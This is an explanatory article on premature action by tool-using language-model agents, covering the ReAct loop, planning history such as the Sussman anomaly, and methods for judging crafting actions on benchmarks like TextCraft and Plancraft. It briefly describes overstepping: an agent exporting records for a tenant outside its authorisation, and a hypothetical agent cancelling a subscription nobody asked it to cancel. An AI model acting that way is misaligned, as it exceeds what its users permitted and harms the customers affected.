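# Premature action in tool-using language-model agents: acting before the goal has been checked

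## Tool-using agents, plans and premature action

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can act as well as answer. It may look up an order, edit a file, pay a refund or craft an item in a game. Premature action is a fault in which the agent changes something before it has found out, or worked out, whether the change is right. The step is usually permitted and looks sensible. Sometimes it turns out to be correct, which makes the fault easy to miss.

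### The agent loop

A run starts with an instruction, such as to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. The model receives this instruction, a description of the available tools and any initial observation of the environment. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a tool's name with its arguments filled in. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

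*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop the form that many later agents share. In the paper's notation, the agent at step t has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of all its observations and actions so far, and uses it to choose its next action aₜ. This context is the agent's only source of information about the present state of the environment. If the agent never queried a charge, the context doesn't contain that charge's status, and the model's general knowledge about charges can't supply it.

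ReAct adds written thoughts to the actions an agent can take. A thought only adds text to the context; it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. Yao and colleagues compare the agent to a cook, who may reason that everything is cut and it is time to heat the water, or may open the fridge to see which dishes are possible. Their agent cycled through thought, action and observation on question-answering tasks, but decided when to think on longer tasks.

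The harness runs each action as soon as the model produces it, and nothing in the pattern marks when the thinking is complete. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* that ordinary agent software thereby merges two separate judgements: whether the proposed action makes sense as the next move, and whether the agent has seen enough evidence to take it.

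In early tests, with one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the written thoughts explain these gains. In its experiments, the gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and changes as slight as synonyms in the examples affected performance. This is a reason not to treat a written thought as proof that the agent has planned. Researchers still use the ReAct loop itself. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other recent models in the same ReAct harness.

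### Read actions and write actions

Tool calls are either read actions or write actions. A read action only returns information, such as the contents of an inventory or the details of an order. A write action changes the environment, for example by issuing a refund, editing a file or crafting an item. Lin and colleagues likewise distinguish information-gathering calls from "consequential actions". Xu and colleagues, who study coding agents, separate file reads and code searches from edits and the final submission of a patch.

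A mistaken read leaves the environment unchanged. The agent loses some time and compute, and it can try a better query. A mistaken write changes the environment, and later steps start from the altered state. The agent may be able to reverse an edit, but it may not recover money it has paid out, and in crafting environments making the wrong item uses up the ingredients. Reads still carry some risk. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that additional observations can increase privacy or security exposure.

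Whether an agent should check before acting depends on the action's effect, not its purpose. Liu and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive science, drawn by Kirsh and Maglio in 1994, between pragmatic actions, which advance a task, and epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice. Turning a whole Rubik's cube to see its far side is epistemic, while twisting one face is pragmatic. Most epistemic actions of software agents are reads, but some are writes. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent can test whether a material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it. This is a sound test, but it changes the environment, so the agent should first consider what the experiment will use up.

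### Premature action and premature commitment

A premature action is a write action that the agent takes before it has observed or worked out the facts and requirements that would justify it. Lin and colleagues formalise the part of this that an outsider can observe. For an action a, let R(a) be the set of things that the agent must establish first. Then

Supported(a) ⟺ for every r in R(a), r is established before a.

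Here, a fact is established only if the task description or an earlier tool result provides valid evidence about the right object at the time of the action. To refund charge C2, for example, an agent needs evidence that C2 is a duplicate, that it currently qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent has only looked up charge C1 and read $49.99, it has established nothing about C2, even if C2 is also for $49.99. Refunding C2 would then be unsupported even if the refund went through for the correct amount.

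An agent can therefore act prematurely and still get a correct result. The same behaviour will produce a wrong refund when the two amounts differ. Under this definition, whether an action is premature also depends on the requirements in R(a), which somebody has to write down. Lin and colleagues specified these requirements case by case for their benchmark and hid them from the agents. Outside a benchmark, two reasonable people may list different requirements and disagree about whether an agent acted too early.

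Premature commitment is a different fault. An agent commits prematurely when it settles on an action, a plan or a reading of the task while the evidence still leaves the matter open, and then fails to revise it. The two often come together, but either can occur alone. Imagine a guest who has promised to bring a cake to dinner. The guest bakes an almond cake, then asks about allergies, learns that somebody cannot eat nuts, leaves the cake at home and buys fruit. Baking was premature, but the guest dropped the plan as soon as the facts were in. Another guest decides on almond cake the moment the invitation arrives, reads the host's warning about nuts and goes on planning an almond cake. This second guest has bought and baked nothing yet, so there has been no premature action, only a commitment that should have given way. (Usage varies in the literature. What Xu and colleagues call premature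 commitment, an edit or submission before the agent has examined the relevant evidence, is premature action in the terms used here.)

It is also harder to tell when an agent commits to an action than when it acts, and the sentence in which it announces its choice is a poor guide. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures the probability a model gave to each available action at points along its reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the reasoning also stated a choice explicitly, the model's preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The preference formed gradually, and an early preference is premature commitment only if the evidence was still open and the model then failed to revise.

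### Missing facts and unfinished reasoning

Premature action takes two forms, which call for different remedies. In one, the agent lacks a fact that it could have looked up. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to export records belonging to three tenants, the separate customers of a shared system. The authorisation covered only two, and the agent ran the export before it had retrieved the missing evidence. More thought would not have helped, because the answer was not in its context.

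In the other form, the agent has every fact it needs but has not worked out what they imply. *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces a simulated retail case in which a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The agent reads the order, which shows payment by gift card. The shop's rules therefore exclude a refund to the Mastercard, but the agent offers it without checking the payment record against the rules, and the customer agrees. A pre-action check then catches the disallowed payment method, and the agent completes the return correctly.

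Liu and colleagues make a similar division between acquiring evidence and transforming it, which means rearranging the available information so that the important relation becomes visible. Older evidence suggests that one deficit can occur without the other. Yao and colleagues classified by hand a sample of failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, 56% of its failures involved invented facts or reasoning and 16% were reasoning errors. With ReAct's lookups, none of the sampled failures involved invented material, and 47% were reasoning errors. These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates, and the only actions were searches and a final answer. Even so, access to the facts did not ensure that the model drew the right conclusion from them.

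The first form is easier to detect because a log of tool calls shows directly that an agent never queried the authorisation. To detect the second, someone has to compare the action with what the observed facts imply. If the agent read everything but didn't check what it implied, and still happened to choose correctly, the log may look no different from a careful agent's. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator can determine what information was available before an action, but not what the model relied on.

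### Failures that resemble it

Stopping too soon is nearly the opposite fault. An agent that declines to refund C2 without checking it avoids a wrong payment but has no grounds for refusing. Lin and colleagues therefore give credit for inaction only after the agent has done the required investigation. An agent can also investigate and then wrongly fail to act. In another case from *EpiSEM-Bench*, the agent retrieved an invoice's status, found it unpaid, and left it unpaid although the rules permitted the payment. A remedy that only makes agents more reluctant to make changes will produce more such cases.

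Doing more than the user asked is a matter of scope. An agent asked to refund a duplicate charge might also cancel the customer's subscription. It may have checked every fact about the subscription first and taken every step in the right order, but the customer didn't ask for the cancellation, and investigating the account further would not make it welcome.

An invalid call is a technical error. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes calls to unavailable actions from calls to available actions that fail because a condition is unmet or because they have no effect in the current state. When the environment rejects a call, the agent receives a signal that something is wrong, but a premature action normally succeeds, and the success message gives the agent no reason to reconsider it.

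### Partial plans and the Sussman anomaly

Researchers in automated planning encountered the unfinished-reasoning problem in the early 1970s, in a world of toy blocks. One of the programs involved was HACKER, described in Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). HACKER wrote small programs to solve problems and improved with practice. Sussman's *Progress Report* on HACKER describes a hand that lifts one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top. The report's sample goals include the conjunction "A on B and B on C".

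Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, works through the problem now called the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on A, and B stands apart with nothing on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, took such goals one at a time, in the order given, assuming they would not interfere. It achieved the first subgoal by removing C from A and putting A on B. But B could not move with A on top, so STRIPS had to take A off again, put B on C and then put A back on B. This took five operations, but three are enough: clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. Starting with the other subgoal produces an even longer plan.

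HACKER "protected" subgoals once it had achieved them. When it detected a conflict between the subgoals, it reversed their order, ran into a second conflict, then allowed a protected subgoal to be violated and ended with the same plan as STRIPS. The short solution requires interleaving the steps for the two subgoals. Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* describe this for a slightly different set of moves, in which the first and last steps serve one subgoal and the middle steps serve the other. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the conflict to reorder the plan. It found that clearing A would disturb B's place on C, so it moved that step ahead of both subgoals.

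Every fact in this problem is available from the start. Putting A on B is legal and satisfies half of the goal, but it is the wrong next move. In the blocks world, the mistake adds two moves. Tate mentions another puzzle, the Keys and Boxes problem, in which such interactions would prevent a planner like STRIPS from finding any solution.

*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) proposed representing a plan as a partial ordering of actions, so that the planner could avoid "premature commitments" to an order of subgoals. The general policy of leaving a decision open until some constraint forces it became known as least commitment. For the three blocks, such a planner would begin with the necessary steps in no fixed order, then find two constraints that settle the order. B must be on C before A goes on B, because B cannot move once A is on top of it. C must come off A before B goes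 on C, because clearing A afterwards would mean taking B off C again.

A partial plan fixes some steps and leaves other steps, quantities or conditions undecided. This is not a defect in itself, but it becomes a problem when an agent executes a step whose correctness depends on an undecided part. A classical planner could discard a bad ordering and search again because it had not yet executed any steps, whereas an agent in a ReAct loop discovers the bad ordering after the harness has run the first step.

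Later work on agent programming addressed when an agent should drop a goal. Under the strictest policy, called blind commitment, an agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) describes a related default in GOAL, a programming language for agents. A GOAL agent cannot have as a goal something it already believes to be true, so a goal lapses once the agent believes it has been achieved, although the language also has an explicit instruction for dropping goals. Blind commitment determines only how long an agent keeps a goal, so an agent that misreads the task will keep pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that wrongly believes it has achieved its goal will stop early.

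De Boer and colleagues also complained that most agent languages of the period represented a goal as a sequence of actions to perform (a "goal-to-do") and had no way to represent the end state those actions should bring about (a "goal-to-be"). An agent that has only the sequence can complete every step, but it has no end state to compare the result with. A goal check compares the current state or the next action with the full requirement, so it needs the end state to be explicit.

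## How to tell whether a crafting action came too early

In a crafting task, an agent holds a stock of items, recipes turn some items into others, and the goal names what to make and how many. The recipes are complete and each craft has a certain result. An evaluator who reads the log afterwards can therefore calculate which crafts the goal required, which is seldom possible for a refund or a code edit. To judge a single craft, the evaluator asks three questions in order:

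1. Is the craft legal in the current state?
2. Does the full requirement, after allowing for stock, still call for this item in this quantity?
3. Can the agent still reach the goal afterwards?

Suppose an agent has 8 planks and must make 2 wooden pickaxes. Two planks make 4 sticks, and each pickaxe takes 3 planks and 2 sticks. The agent makes a batch of sticks, then a pickaxe, then another batch of sticks. The second batch was a mistake, because the agent already had exactly the 3 planks and 2 sticks it needed for the second pickaxe, and making more sticks left it with only 1 plank.

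### Legality, need and reachability

A craft is legal if the recipe exists and its ingredients are in stock. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) write this condition as pre(a) ⊆ s in *ACPBench*, a set of planning questions for language models. The formula means that every precondition of action a holds in state s. A short program can check this using only the recipe list and the current inventory. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), a language model infers such rules from records of crafts that succeeded or failed, and a programmer can turn them into Python checks. These rules predict whether a craft will fail, so they would allow the second batch of sticks, which takes 2 planks when the agent has 3.

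Whether a crafting action was needed depends on the goal. The closest idea in planning theory is justification, where an action is unjustified if the plan still works without it. Kokel and colleagues note that finding unnecessary actions is computationally hard in general, but that checking whether one particular action can be removed is quick. However, this check requires a complete plan that works. An evaluator judging a crafting action halfway through a run, or in a run that failed, doesn't have one and must work out from the goal whether the action was needed.

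A goal is reachable if some sequence of legal actions still leads to it, and a state with no such sequence is a dead end. The evaluator should check whether the goal was reachable before the craft as well as after it, since the craft didn't cause the dead end if the goal was already unreachable. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), a test set based on Minecraft crafting, includes tasks that are impossible from the start because key materials were deliberately removed. These make up 17% of the data.

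The three properties are distinct enough to test separately. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the harder version of ACPBench, which has eight kinds of question, with 130 of each. Three of those kinds are applicability (the planning term for legality), justification and reachability.

### Calculating what the goal requires

The calculation starts at the target and works down the recipe tree. For each item i, let

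- gᵢ be the number the goal itself asks for, which is zero for most items
- sᵢ be the number in stock
- yᵢ be the number that one run of its recipe produces
- qᵢⱼ be the number of i that one run of the recipe for item j uses
- nᵢ be the number of times the agent still has to run the recipe for i.

Then the total demand for i, and the number of runs that will meet it, are

Dᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ nⱼ

nᵢ = ⌈max(0, Dᵢ − sᵢ) / yᵢ⌉

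The sum covers every recipe that uses i, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number because an agent can't run half a recipe. The evaluator must calculate every item that uses i before i itself. A raw material has no recipe, so the calculation stops there with a shortfall of max(0, Dᵢ − sᵢ), the amount the agent needs but doesn't have.

The demand for each item has to be added up across the whole recipe tree before it is rounded up to full batches. Suppose the goal is one wooden pickaxe and one wooden shovel, each of which uses 2 sticks. Sticks appear under both tools in the tree, but a single batch of 4 covers both. Rounding up separately on each branch gives two batches and wastes 2 planks. Factory planning software does a similar calculation when it turns customer orders into orders for parts.

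Language models can also state the procedure after seeing enough failures. For *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), a strong model read excerpts from 49 crafting tasks, many of which had failed, and wrote advice for a weaker agent. One rule was to trace the whole recipe tree down to raw materials and calculate the total needed of each before starting to craft.

The number gᵢ depends on how the goal is worded. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents TextCraft-Synth, a crafting test with invented items. Items the agent already holds don't count towards the goal, so an agent that starts with 2 wooden pickaxes and is told to craft 3 must finish with 5. The evaluator should set gᵢ to 5, which gives three crafts. If the instruction had been to end up with 3 pickaxes, one craft would be enough. An error in gᵢ also affects the amount required of every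 ingredient used to make the item.

To judge a craft during a run, the evaluator repeats the calculation using the stock held just before that craft. The craft is needed for the goal if nᵢ is at least 1. If one command runs the recipe several times, the number of runs must not exceed nᵢ.

When each item has only one recipe and no item is needed, directly or indirectly, to make itself, the same calculation also shows whether the goal is reachable. Any successful run has to make the remaining pickaxes, which requires sticks, so it has to craft at least the calculated number of batches. The values of nᵢ are therefore minimums, and the goal is reachable exactly when no raw material has a shortfall. In that case, the agent can reach the goal by crafting each item's ingredients before the item itself.

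It also follows that, under these conditions, a legal craft that the goal still calls for can't cause a dead end, because the agent had to make it anyway and the other required crafts remain possible. A finished pickaxe doesn't obstruct later crafts, whereas a step towards the goal in the blocks world could obstruct a later step.

### Two pickaxes from eight planks

For the 2 pickaxes, the calculation runs as follows:

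- Pickaxes: the goal asks for 2, there are none in stock and each craft makes 1, so n = 2.
- Sticks: two pickaxes use 2 × 2 = 4, there are none in stock and a batch makes 4, so n = 1.
- Planks: the pickaxes use 2 × 3 = 6 and the batch of sticks uses 2, which makes 8. The stock is 8, so the shortfall is 0.

Making one batch of sticks leaves the agent with 6 planks and 4 sticks, exactly enough for two pickaxes. The first pickaxe leaves 3 planks and 2 sticks, and the second uses them up.

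The agent described earlier starts in the same way but makes sticks again at the third step:

| Action | Planks | Sticks | Pickaxes | Legal? | Needed? | Goal reachable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – | Yes |
| Craft 4 sticks | 6 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Craft 1 pickaxe | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Craft 4 sticks | 1 | 6 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Just before the third craft, the agent needs one more pickaxe, which takes 2 sticks and 3 planks. It has exactly that, so the number of batches still required is zero. After the craft it has 6 sticks but only 1 plank, which is 2 planks short, and no recipe turns sticks back into planks.

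The environment accepts all three crafts. It first reports an error if the agent then tries to craft the second pickaxe without enough planks. The loss is permanent by then, so an agent that relies on error messages will discover this mistake too late.

An agent can make this mistake by treating each pickaxe as a separate job. A pickaxe needs 2 sticks and sticks come in batches of 4, but the agent makes a batch and then a pickaxe, and then repeats both steps. This plan uses 10 planks. The agent could have avoided the error by adding up the required materials at the start, or by checking its inventory for leftover sticks before making the second batch.

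With 10 planks in stock, the same plan would succeed. The agent would have 3 planks left after the second batch, make its second pickaxe and finish with 4 unused sticks. The second batch would still be unnecessary by the deletion test, since the remaining three crafts produce two pickaxes without it. (Deleting the first batch instead would leave no sticks for the first pickaxe.) With 9 planks, the plan fails again. The agent makes the same mistake in each case, but the spare planks determine whether it can still complete the task. The evaluator should therefore record need and reachability separately, because an unneeded craft is a mistake even when the agent has enough materials to finish.

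### When recipes offer a choice

The formula assumes that there is one way to make each item, but many crafting games offer several. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TextCraft, a text game built on Minecraft recipes. Some of its recipes accept any item from a category, so a beehive can use oak planks or another kind of plank. The demand for oak planks then depends on which kind the agent uses for the beehive, so the evaluator cannot simply add it up.

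An agent might have 2 oak planks and 2 birch planks, and need to make 4 sticks and 1 oak pressure plate. Two planks of either kind make the sticks, but the plate takes 2 oak planks. If the agent makes the sticks from oak, the craft is legal and produces a needed item in the right quantity, but it leaves no oak for the plate, so the goal can no longer be reached. An action can make a needed item and still put the goal out of reach in this way only when some item has more than one recipe.

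The evaluator therefore has to search, picking a recipe for each item, running the calculation, and trying another combination if a raw material falls short. Ten items with two recipes each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and more if the agent may make some batches of an item one way and some the other. Dagan and colleagues' planner for their test set uses depth-first search, which follows one choice of recipe to its end before trying the next, and it stores results to avoid repeating work. It considers only recipes that could contribute to the target and gives up after 30 seconds. If a planner like this runs out of time, the evaluator still can't tell whether the goal is reachable.

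Theorists have analysed the difficulty using Petri nets, a mathematical model in which "transitions" consume tokens from some places and produce tokens in others, much as recipes consume and produce items. In this field, making at least the required number of a target is called coverability. *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets* (Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as NP-complete for nets without cycles, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large case. A proposed answer gives the number of times to run each transition, and sorting the transitions so that producers come before consumers turns those numbers into a workable sequence.

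An evaluator can write the numbers of runs as unknowns and let a solver look for them. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) sets out the fact that makes this valid. In a net without cycles, a target state is reachable if and only if some whole, non-negative numbers of runs account for the difference between the start and the target. For the pickaxes, let a be the batches of sticks and b the pickaxe crafts. Leftovers are allowed, so the conditions are

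planks: 8 − 2a − 3b ≥ 0

sticks: 4a − 2b ≥ 0

pickaxes: b ≥ 2

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2. After the unneeded second batch, the agent has 1 plank and still needs b ≥ 1, so the plank condition becomes 1 − 2a − 3b ≥ 0, which has no solution. This proves that the agent can no longer reach the goal, without listing any sequences. If an item has alternative recipes, each recipe gets its own unknown. Crafting tasks in agent tests are usually small enough for a solver to handle, since NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases.

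When recipes form a cycle, a solution to the conditions no longer guarantees that the goal is reachable. For example, Minecraft players can craft nine iron ingots into a block and turn the block back into ingots. With recipes like these, numbers that satisfy the conditions may describe a plan that uses an item before the agent has any. If there is no solution, the goal is still certainly out of reach.

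### The same mistake with unlimited materials

Now let the agent fetch more planks whenever it likes. TextCraft supplies raw materials in this way: an item that has no recipe is available through a "get" command. (Planks do have a recipe there, but treating them as raw keeps the comparison simple.) The agent starts with the same 8 planks and makes the same mistake:

| Action | Planks | Sticks | Pickaxes | Planks still to fetch |
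|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Craft 4 sticks | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Craft 1 pickaxe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft 4 sticks | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Get 2 planks | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft 1 pickaxe | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The agent succeeds in five actions where three would have been enough, and it has four sticks left over. The third action is again unnecessary. A test that records only success would count this run as a pass and the earlier one as a failure, although the agent made the same choice in both.

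Extra steps can still cause failure when the number of steps is limited. Prasad and colleagues limited their TextCraft agents to 20 steps per attempt, and Liu, Li and Klinkner used the same cap. In one failed run from *SynAct*, the agent issued the command to craft 4 sticks from 2 planks six times. If all six crafts succeeded, they would produce 24 sticks, enough for twelve pickaxes, and use nearly a third of the allowed steps.

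When materials are unlimited, the evaluator can measure waste by counting steps. Dagan and colleagues subtract the length of their planner's solution from the number of actions the agent took, and average the difference over successful runs. The difference for the run above is 2. Their planner searches over recipes and can miss a shorter sequence of actions, so a run that scores zero may not be the shortest possible. The average also leaves out failed runs, so in a test with fixed stock it would exclude those in which an unneeded craft led to a dead end.

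Some surplus is legitimate, since an agent that needs 1 sign has to make 3 if the recipe produces 3 at a time. A TextCraft prompt in *BiPACE* (2026) allows agents to produce more of the target than the goal requires. Under that instruction, an evaluator shouldn't mark down spare copies of the target, but an extra batch of an intermediate item still uses steps without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

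When an agent can retry a task with its materials restored, a fixed stock works much like an unlimited one. In one comparison, Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent up to 25 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They describe this as optimistic because it assumes that crafting can be reversed and the environment reset between attempts. An agent with a single stock of materials can't start over, so it should be judged on its first attempt.

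### What a log of crafts leaves open

The three questions show whether a crafting action was correct, but a correct action may still have been premature, because the agent may have made a lucky guess.

An agent can complete a small task by luck. In the pickaxe example, an agent that picks at random among the legal crafts must make sticks first, because nothing else is possible. At each of the next two steps it has two choices, and only the pickaxe is right. It will therefore complete the task one time in four without any planning, and the log of a successful run will be identical to that of an agent that calculated the demand. One reason Kokel and colleagues give for testing the component skills separately is that reaching a goal doesn't necessarily show that an agent can plan.

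Liu, Li and Klinkner ran each training task eight times and compared the different actions the agent took from the same state, to find the decisions that affected the outcome. Repeating a task in this way also helps to rule out lucky guesses, because the random agent would succeed in all eight runs with a probability of (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. But repetition can't rule out a fixed habit that happens to suit the task. An agent that makes a pickaxe whenever it can will succeed every time here, whether or not it has looked at the number in the goal.

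Changing the goal can help show whether an agent is acting out of habit or working out what the goal requires. The agent could start with the same 8 planks and recipes, but be asked for 1 pickaxe and 6 sticks. After crafting one batch of sticks and one pickaxe, it again has 3 planks and 2 sticks. A second batch of sticks now completes the task, while a second pickaxe would use up all the materials and leave the task impossible to finish. The inventory and the legal crafts are the same as before, but the right choice is the opposite. An agent that repeatedly chooses correctly under both goals is at least taking the goal into account.

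A wrong craft is also ambiguous evidence that the agent acted too early. An agent may make the unneeded sticks because it never added up how many it needed, or because it did but rounded up separately for each pickaxe. Only the first agent acted too early, but the crafts look the same in the log. If the agent wrote out its reasoning, an explicit total before the craft is evidence that it worked out the requirement first, though not proof.

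Missing facts are easier to detect, because the log records whether the agent saw the recipe and the stock before it crafted. This check is most informative when the items are invented, as in TextCraft-Synth, because a model can't have learned their recipes in training. An agent that crafts such an item before the recipe appears in its context is guessing, even if it succeeds. Lin and colleagues' evidence-based scoring applies the same principle to refunds and other changes to records.

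## How agents fail in crafting tests

Crafting tests differ in whether an agent can replace materials it has used up and in which facts it has to look up for itself, and both differences matter for premature action. A log can show that an agent skipped a recipe lookup only if the recipe wasn't in its prompt.

### The test environments

TextCraft, Prasad and colleagues' text game, has three commands: get, craft and inventory. Raw materials are free and unlimited. The prompt names the target and lists recipes, many of them irrelevant. One task, to make black stained glass, lists 13 recipes, but the agent needs only two. The agent sees its stock only when it uses the inventory command.

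Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, tested agents on 100 TextCraft tasks, grouped by the depth of the recipe tree, with 31 tasks at depth 1, 41 at depth 2, 25 at depth 3 and only 3 at depth 4. A run passes if the agent produces the target within 30 turns, and saying the task is complete does not count. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, with a method called Prefix-GRPO, which starts many practice runs partway through a stronger model's successful runs. The trained agent succeeded in 81.6% of runs, against 33.9% for the untrained model. Its success rate fell from 99.6% at depth 1 to 93.0% at depth 2, 50.0% at depth 3 and 4.2% at depth 4.

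Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PGPO*, reported scores of 43% to 48% on TextCraft for four trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Those models were older and had only 20 steps, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

TextCraft-Synth, the version with invented items, also has a recipe search. Gandhi and colleagues set the difficulty by the depth of the recipe tree, which is 2–3 for easy tasks, 4–6 for medium and 7–9 for hard. Their agents write short Python programs and can hand part of a task to a new copy of themselves. One program can contain several crafts, so an evaluator looking for premature action has to log every call inside it. The environment can also verify each delegated part exactly, but only that the copy made what it was told to make, so the copy still succeeds if the parent agent orders a batch of sticks the task doesn't need.

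Plancraft gives the agent a fixed stock of items and has it use the Minecraft crafting screen. The agent moves items between 46 numbered slots, nine of which form a 3 × 3 grid. When the grid matches a recipe, the product appears in an output slot, and removing it uses up the ingredients. The agent can therefore take back a misplaced ingredient but can't undo a finished craft. It can also smelt items. The stock includes 4, 8 or 16 distractor items, and the agent sees the whole stock after every move. It doesn't see the recipes unless the experimenter turns on a search tool. The environment corrects badly formed commands but doesn't warn the agent about valid moves that serve no purpose.

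Dagan and colleagues tested models on 117 Plancraft tasks, 20 of them impossible, with five runs per task and a limit of 30 steps. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, did best. On the solvable tasks, it succeeded in 18% of runs when it could only move and smelt items, 26% when it could also write down thoughts, and 67% when it could also search for recipes. Not knowing the recipes therefore explains a large part of its failures. But on tasks that combine several types of recipe, search raised its success rate only from 12% to 42%, so having the right recipe was often not enough.

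*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) presents MineCollab, a benchmark in which two to five agents share a Minecraft world. Its test set includes 100 crafting tasks. Each agent starts with some of the materials, and some agents can't see the crafting plan, so they have to ask what the others hold, pass items across and explain the plan where necessary. A task scores 1 if the agents make the item and 0 otherwise. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 47% of crafting tasks, GPT-4o in 17% and Llama 3.3 70B in 16%. Success fell by more than 15% when agents had to explain a plan that others couldn't see.

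| Test | Materials | Facts the agent has to look up | Cost of an unneeded craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Unlimited | Its own stock | Turns |
| TextCraft-Synth | A starting stock | Recipes | Turns and stock |
| Plancraft | Fixed | Recipes, if search is available | Turns and irreplaceable stock |
| MineCollab | Divided between agents, who can collect more | Its own stock, the others' stock and sometimes the recipe | Time and some stock |

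None of these scores comes from a leading model of late 2026, so they are more useful for showing how agents fail than for estimating how often current agents fail.

### What 147 failed runs ended on

Wang and colleagues ran their trained agent eight times on each of the 100 tasks. Of the 800 runs, 653 succeeded and 147 failed. Wang and colleagues then sorted the failures by the last thing the environment reported:

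| Last observation | Runs |
|---|---|
| The item is unavailable | 46 |
| The agent has too few ingredients for the craft | 42 |
| The agent has crafted something other than the target | 30 |
| The agent is still acquiring items | 26 |
| The action is invalid | 1 |

These counts add up to 145, which leaves two runs outside the published categories. The agent had learned the command format, since only one failed run ended on an invalid action. Most of the other endings involved the resources the agent had, could get or still needed.

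The table shows what each agent was doing when its run ended, which may not be why it failed. All 147 failed runs ended at the 30-turn limit, and the table classifies only the last turn of each, or 147 of 4,410 turns. If an agent spent its planks on the wrong item at turn 5 and was still collecting replacements at turn 30, its run would count as "still acquiring items", although the mistake was a craft made 25 turns earlier.

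The success rates and run counts at each depth imply 1 failure at depth 1, 23 at depth 2, 100 at depth 3 and 23 at depth 4. Tasks at depths 3 and 4, which have the most intermediate items to keep track of, make up 28% of the test set but account for 84% of the failures.

Most of the failures occurred on tasks that the agent could complete. It solved 96 of the 100 tasks at least once in eight attempts. The four tasks it never solved account for 32 failed runs, and the other 115 failures were on tasks it solved in another run. The goal, recipes and materials were the same in every run of a task, so the outcome depended on what the agent did. These results are equally consistent with an occasional badly timed craft and with an agent that sometimes gets stuck in a loop.

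Successful runs took 8 turns on average, so a typical task left more than 20 turns to spare. One unneeded craft uses a turn or two, plus the turns needed to replace the materials. That would rarely use up the whole allowance, although it matters more on a deep task. In most of the failed runs, then, the agent must have kept doing something unproductive. In the failed run that Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate, the agent made some progress towards a magma block, then kept going back for ingredients until its turns ran out.

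### The black-dye loop

Cao and colleagues published a similar loop in enough detail to follow. The task was to craft black stained glass, which takes 8 glass and 1 black dye. The dye takes either 1 ink sac or 1 wither rose. The agent was Llama-2-7B, trained with a rival method that rewards individual steps. The run began as follows:

| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | inventory | Empty |
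| 2 | get black stained glass | Refused |
| 3 | inventory | Empty |
| 4 | get 8 glass | 8 glass |
| 5 | get 1 black dye | Refused |
| 6 | inventory | 8 glass |
| 7 | get 1 ink sac | 1 ink sac |
| 8 | get 1 wither rose | 1 wither rose |
| 9 | get 1 black dye | Refused |
| 10 | inventory | 8 glass, 1 ink sac, 1 wither rose |
| 11 | get 1 ink sac | 1 more ink sac |

After step 7, the agent could have finished in two commands by turning the ink sac into dye and then combining the dye with the glass. Instead, it fetched a second source of dye, asked for the finished dye again and was refused again. At step 10, the inventory listed everything the agent needed, but in its next thought the agent wrote that it had no ingredients. It then repeated the cycle until it ran out of steps.

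The agent also misread the recipes. In its reasoning, it listed black concrete powder as a possible ingredient of black dye, but in the prompt the dye is an ingredient of the powder. The agent had found recipes that mention black dye without keeping track of whether the dye was an ingredient or the product.

The agent failed to craft when it should have, rather than crafting too early. In the steps Cao and colleagues show, it issued no craft command, and it checked its inventory four times in the first ten. Telling it to check more often would not have helped, because it already had the relevant fact and failed to use it. Making it more reluctant to craft would have made matters worse. In the same case study, the agent trained with PGPO, which writes a short pseudocode plan before it starts, also tried to get the glass and the dye directly. But once it had a wither rose, it crafted the dye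 and then the glass.

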